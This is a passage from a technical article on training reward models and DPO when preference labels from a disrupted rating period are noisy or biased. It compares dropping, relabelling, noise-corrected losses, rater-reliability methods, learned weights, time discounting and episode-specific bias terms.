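Labels from a bad period are most likely to be concentrated in one topic when the event that disrupted rating also created the topic. For example, almost all questions about a new disease might arrive in the first weeks of an outbreak, when raters are anxious and the facts are uncertain. If those questions make up 2,000 of 100,000 labels and the reward model's accuracy on them falls by 20 percentage points, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. A developer who checks only overall accuracy would probably miss this, so accuracy needs checking by topic.

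Published warnings about label noise mostly concern noise spread throughout a dataset. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on preference training with noisy labels, cites earlier work in which a 10% increase in the noise rate could reduce DPO's win rate by 30%. Even if a bad period covered a tenth of the labels and all of those labels were flipped, the overall flip rate would rise by at most 10 percentage points.

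### Dropping labels or collecting them again

If an episode is spread evenly over all topics and holds a tenth of the labels, dropping it increases the random error of the estimates by about 5%. That increase is small enough to accept when the developer can't tell whether the episode added noise or bias. If the episode is concentrated on one topic, dropping it may leave the reward model with no labels on that topic.

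Pan and colleagues propose dropping individual labels instead of whole periods. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the reward model's scores for answers of similar meaning and leaves out the labels that fit worst, with the share to leave out set in advance. This suits isolated mistakes, but if every label on a topic has the same bias, the labels agree with one another and the method would have no basis for removing them.

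Relabelling is the most dependable remedy when a bad period is concentrated in one topic. In the disease example, relabelling all 2,000 pairs would add 2% to the number of labels collected. For a larger topic, relabelling a random sample also provides an estimate of what went wrong. As with repeat items, extra mismatches between old and new labels in both directions suggest noise, while mismatches mostly in one direction suggest that the old labels were biased or that the raters have since learned something.

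The sample of choices to relabel should be random. A developer who relabels only the choices that contradict the current reward model will correct the mistakes that disagree with the model and leave those that agree with it, which pulls the data towards what the model already predicts.

### Label smoothing and the noise-corrected loss

A developer who wants to keep noisy labels can change the loss function. Let ε_k be the flip rate in period k, so that each episode has its own rate. L(chosen) is the ordinary loss for the recorded label, and L(rejected) is the loss the opposite label would have given. Label smoothing treats each label as partly a vote for the other answer:

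(1 − ε_k) × L(chosen) + ε_k × L(rejected)

The noise-corrected loss from Chowdhury and colleagues subtracts the second part and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε_k) × L(chosen) − ε_k × L(rejected)] / (1 − 2ε_k)

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. The two formulas differ mainly by a minus sign, but they have opposite effects on the reward gap. With a true preference of 80%, a flip rate of 20% and plenty of labels, a reward model would learn the following.

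| Loss | Learned preference | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 0.75 |
| Label smoothing | 61% | 0.44 |
| Noise-corrected | 80% | 1.39 |

Flipped labels already shrink the reward gap, and label smoothing shrinks it further. Smoothing helps when each pair has only one label, as most do. The ordinary loss keeps increasing the gap on such a pair, even if the label is wrong, while smoothing with a rate of 20% stops increasing it at 1.39. The corrected loss increases the gap more strongly than the ordinary one and has no lower limit, so a large reward model can memorise wrong labels unless training stops early or includes a penalty on large gaps.

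A third loss puts the flips inside the logarithm:

−ln[(1 − ε_k) × P(chosen) + ε_k × P(rejected)]

Here P is the reward model's probability for each answer. With enough labels, this loss also leads to the correct 80%, and it can't fall below zero. On close pairs it weights each label in proportion to 1 − 2ε_k, which is the most efficient weighting. Its minimum is in the right place if the flip rate is right, though Chowdhury and colleagues object that its average value differs from that of the clean loss.

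They tested smoothing and the corrected loss on film reviews. A program that detects sentiment supplied the true preferences, and they then flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels at random. They scored the trained language models on how positive their reviews were, up to a maximum of 1.

| Training labels and loss | DPO | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
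| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, noise-corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss did best in both columns, but this was an easy case for it. The noise was uniform, the researchers knew its rate, and they had removed pairs whose answers were nearly equal.

With real labels, the developer has to estimate the flip rate from gold items or repeated items, and overestimating it is worse than underestimating it. If the true rate is 20% and the developer corrects for 10%, a true 80% preference comes out as 73%. Correcting for 30% gives 95%, which is more than double the true reward gap. A more cautious option is to correct only for the extra noise in the episode. If flips rise from 20% to 30%, treating ordinary weeks as clean and giving the episode a rate of 17% puts labels from both periods on the same scale.

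### Flip rates learned during training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability for each rater while the language model is training. Let η be the rater's reliability, which is 1 minus the flip rate, and P the model's current probability for the recorded choice. The probability that the label is correct is

w = ηP / [ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P)]

If a rater's reliability is 80% and the model gives the recorded choice a 90% probability, w is 97%. If the model gives it only 10%, w falls to 31%, and the label then counts more toward the other answer than the recorded one. The rater's new reliability is the average of w over their labels, and the two steps repeat throughout training.

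The same equations would work with one reliability per episode, or one for each rater in each episode, though Cao and colleagues did not try this. In their closest test, they simulated two annotators, kept one's labels fixed, and flipped more and more of the other's. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones.

They also used real disagreement among the 227 human raters in the MultiPref dataset. They measured the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. For a Llama 3 model, the win rate adjusted for answer length rose from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1% with their method. For a Mistral model, it rose from 28.8% to 31.8%.

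The largest gain on that measure, from 28.5% to 35.5%, came from another dataset and required a starting reliability of 90%. With three other starting values, the win rate was about 31%, so tuning probably accounts for part of the gain. That dataset's labels came from AI judges and had no injected noise. On the length-adjusted measure, the fixed noise correction did no better there than ordinary DPO. It scored 28.1% with Mistral, and 37.3% with Llama 3, where DPO scored 40.8%.

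Cao and colleagues warn that their method could fail if the starting model is badly wrong, because it would then give high confidence to incorrect labels. An episode creates a similar risk. If raters learn from the news that a common medicine is dangerous, their new choices will contradict the model, which may treat those choices as errors and flip the labels.

### Reliability-guided optimisation

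If several people judge each pair, their agreement provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, uses this evidence in reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO). RGPO first estimates the raters' reliability and the most likely verdict on each pair, using a version of the Dawid-Skene model that allows ties. It then drops pairs whose most likely verdict is a tie and weights the rest by how strongly the reliable raters agree.

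For example, a pair gets a weight of 0.51 if five equally reliable raters split 3–2, and 0.88 if they all agree. The weights reduce the influence of disputed pairs without removing them. RGPO removes pairs mostly at the tie stage. On MultiPref, simple averaging classed 12% of the 10,461 pairs as ties, while RGPO classed 29%.

These tests used real disagreement, with no injected flips. For Llama 3 on MultiPref, RGPO raised DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts and an AI judge, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Using the agreement weights without the reliability estimates gave 42.5%, so most of the benefit came from better verdicts. Results for a Qwen model were mixed, and RGPO lowered DPO's Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%.

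The largest improvement was on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, where Llama 3 scored 6.1% with SimPO, a variant of DPO, and RGPO raised this to 26.1%. The same model scored 36.9% before any preference training, so RGPO reduced the loss from that training but didn't eliminate it. HelpSteer2 lacks rater identifiers, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead.

Like the basic Dawid-Skene model, RGPO gives each rater one reliability score for the whole dataset. Giving each rater a separate score for the episode would account for a bad week, but Huang and colleagues found that very low scores mostly belonged to raters with few labels, so a short episode would produce many unreliable estimates. The agreement weights could also make a shared bias worse. If a news story leads all five raters to choose the cautious answer, the pair receives the highest possible weight.

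### Learned weights

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to assign a weight to each label. Its inputs are the sum and the difference of the model's implicit rewards for the two answers. Qu and colleagues translate prompts into Chinese and back into English, and favour weights that keep the model's preferences the same when the wording changes. Earlier methods of this kind learned weights by checking the model against a small set of trusted labels.

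The researchers randomly flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in two datasets, one of summaries and one of dialogues, to test whether the network would give the flipped labels lower weights.

| Dataset and injected flip rate | Mean weight, unflipped labels | Mean weight, flipped labels | Flipped labels' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| Summaries, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
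| Dialogues, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| Dialogues, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

With 20% of the summary labels flipped, the weights halved the flipped labels' influence. The network failed to separate clean labels from flipped ones when 40% of the dialogue labels were flipped. Qu and colleagues suggest that longer training might help. Errors in the original labels may also have contributed. The dialogues come from HH-RLHF, where Pan and colleagues' program flagged 39% of labels as suspicious. If a fifth of the original labels were wrong, randomly flipping 40% of the labels would make 44% of them wrong, which leaves almost nothing to learn from.

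An AI judge compared the resulting models with one trained by ordinary DPO on the same flipped labels. At 20% noise, the model trained with learned weights won 61.6% of comparisons on summaries and 65.1% on dialogues. On dialogues at 40% noise, it won 40.6%, lost about 17% and tied the rest, while the model trained with the noise-corrected loss won 41.4%. A model trained with a fixed weighting formula won 37.5%, so most of the benefit at 40% noise probably didn't come from recognising bad labels.

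The network doesn't use dates, so it would have to detect a bad week from that week's labels alone. Its consistency check would also miss many biases. For example, a model that has learned to score long answers higher will usually do so however the prompt is worded.

### Discounting older labels

Some methods do use dates. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose non-stationary DPO, which multiplies the loss on a label from time t by

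γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a label counts half as much after about 14 time steps. The aim is to learn what people prefer now, which makes the method suitable for drift.

The language model experiments with non-stationary DPO used only simulated time steps. In one, the labels moved gradually from survey opinions in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In others, the labels switched from one AI scoring model or standard to another at a chosen time step. When the switch was late and affected many pairs, the difference in accuracy between the two methods reached 20 percentage points. With no drift, they did about equally well.

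The test labels always came from the newest period, so models scored better if they followed the latest change. That is the wrong target if the change is temporary. With ten weeks of equal numbers of labels and a weekly γ of 0.8, a bad final week would have 22% of the total weight, compared with 10% under ordinary training. If the bad week came first, the discount would reduce its share to 3%.

Son and colleagues mention that the discount could centre on a date other than the present and reduce the weight of labels on both sides of it, but they leave this to future work. Centring it on week five would give a bad week ten about 5% of the weight, but it would also reduce the weight of good labels from weeks one and nine. If the dates of the bad period are known, giving that period its own weight is simpler and wastes less good data. Discounting old ratings also made Koren's film predictions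 worse.

### Why noise corrections leave bias in place

A noise correction assumes that errors have pulled the recorded preference towards 50%, so it moves the preference away from 50%. If bias has reversed the preference, the correction moves it further from the true value. In the second row of the dilution table, bias turns a true 60% preference into 44%, and correcting for a 20% flip rate lowers it to 40%.

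Reducing the weight of labels from an episode brings the result closer to that of the other weeks only if those weeks contain labels on the same topic. If every label on the new disease has the same bias and all their weights are halved, the reward model still learns to prefer the same answer, but more slowly.

*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that training a language model to match a reward model's scores did about as well as DPO on unbiased datasets and significantly better on biased ones, especially with an added penalty that makes training more cautious. Such caution can limit how far a language model exploits a bias. But it doesn't identify which preferences from a particular week were mistaken, and a reward model trained only on that week's labels would pass the error on to the language model.

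### Adding an episode term

Removing a bias requires a model of the bias. Koren's day-specific terms did this for star ratings, but a term that raises or lowers every answer equally cancels out of a comparison. An episode term for preference labels therefore has to depend on some feature of the answers, such as length or caution. If x is that feature and b is the strength of the temporary bias, then during the episode

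P(A preferred to B) = logistic function of r(A) − r(B) + b × [x(A) − x(B)]

The bias term b is zero in ordinary weeks. The developer estimates b and the rewards together during training, then discards b and keeps the rewards. In the first section's example, correctly estimating b as 0.63 would restore the true 80% preference.

Separating b from the rewards requires labels on similar answers from before or after the episode. It also requires some pairs from the episode where the longer answer is better and some where it is worse. The number of labels is less of an obstacle. If the ordinary preferences are well known and one answer in each pair is clearly longer, 1,600 labels on close pairs would estimate b to within about 0.1. With 100 labels, the margin would be about 0.4, which could leave much of the bias in place.

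If every label on a topic comes from the episode, the developer can't distinguish a general taste for caution that week from a sound judgement about the new disease. An episode term could still help if the bias affected other topics equally, because the model could estimate it from labels on those topics. If the reaction was confined to the disease, the developer would need new labels. The term also can't correct for bias in features left out of the model, or show whether the change was a mistake. If raters had good reason to become more cautious, removing b would remove what they learned.

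Similar terms can describe other kinds of episode. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish uniform flips from noise that is greatest on close pairs, as when raters perceive only part of the difference between two answers. If tired raters perceive half of every gap, a 99% preference falls to 91%, whereas a 20% flip rate would lower it to 79%. For a 60% preference, the two give almost the same result, 55% and 56%. Clear-cut gold items could therefore show which kind of noise is present. For the tired raters, the reward model should halve the gap during the episode instead of using a flip rate.

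*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on graded labels by learning thresholds for how large a reward gap has to be before raters move from one grade to the next, such as from "slightly better" to "better". On new data, the models came within one grade of the rater's choice about 85% of the time. If the rating page or scale changes, a developer could fit separate thresholds for labels collected before and after the change while keeping the same rewards, so that freer use of "significantly better" wouldn't inflate the reward gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues haven't tested this extension.

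### The missing test on real episodes

None of the experiments above uses a real, dated episode. Chowdhury, Qu and their colleagues injected label flips, Son and colleagues simulated the passage of time, and the human disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 wasn't linked to any event. The results show how the methods handle random errors, differences between raters and simulated drift. Feedback collected in the week after a major news story could combine noise, bias and new prompts in ways that none of these tests covers.

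Researchers could start with the smaller Chatbot Arena release, which includes the text and appears to cover the surge in "both are bad" votes in August 2024. They could train one reward model with the August votes at full weight, others with those votes dropped, down-weighted or corrected, and another with an episode term. They could then compare the models on held-out votes from June and July. Because the surge was in absolute verdicts, the choices between A and B may need no correction.
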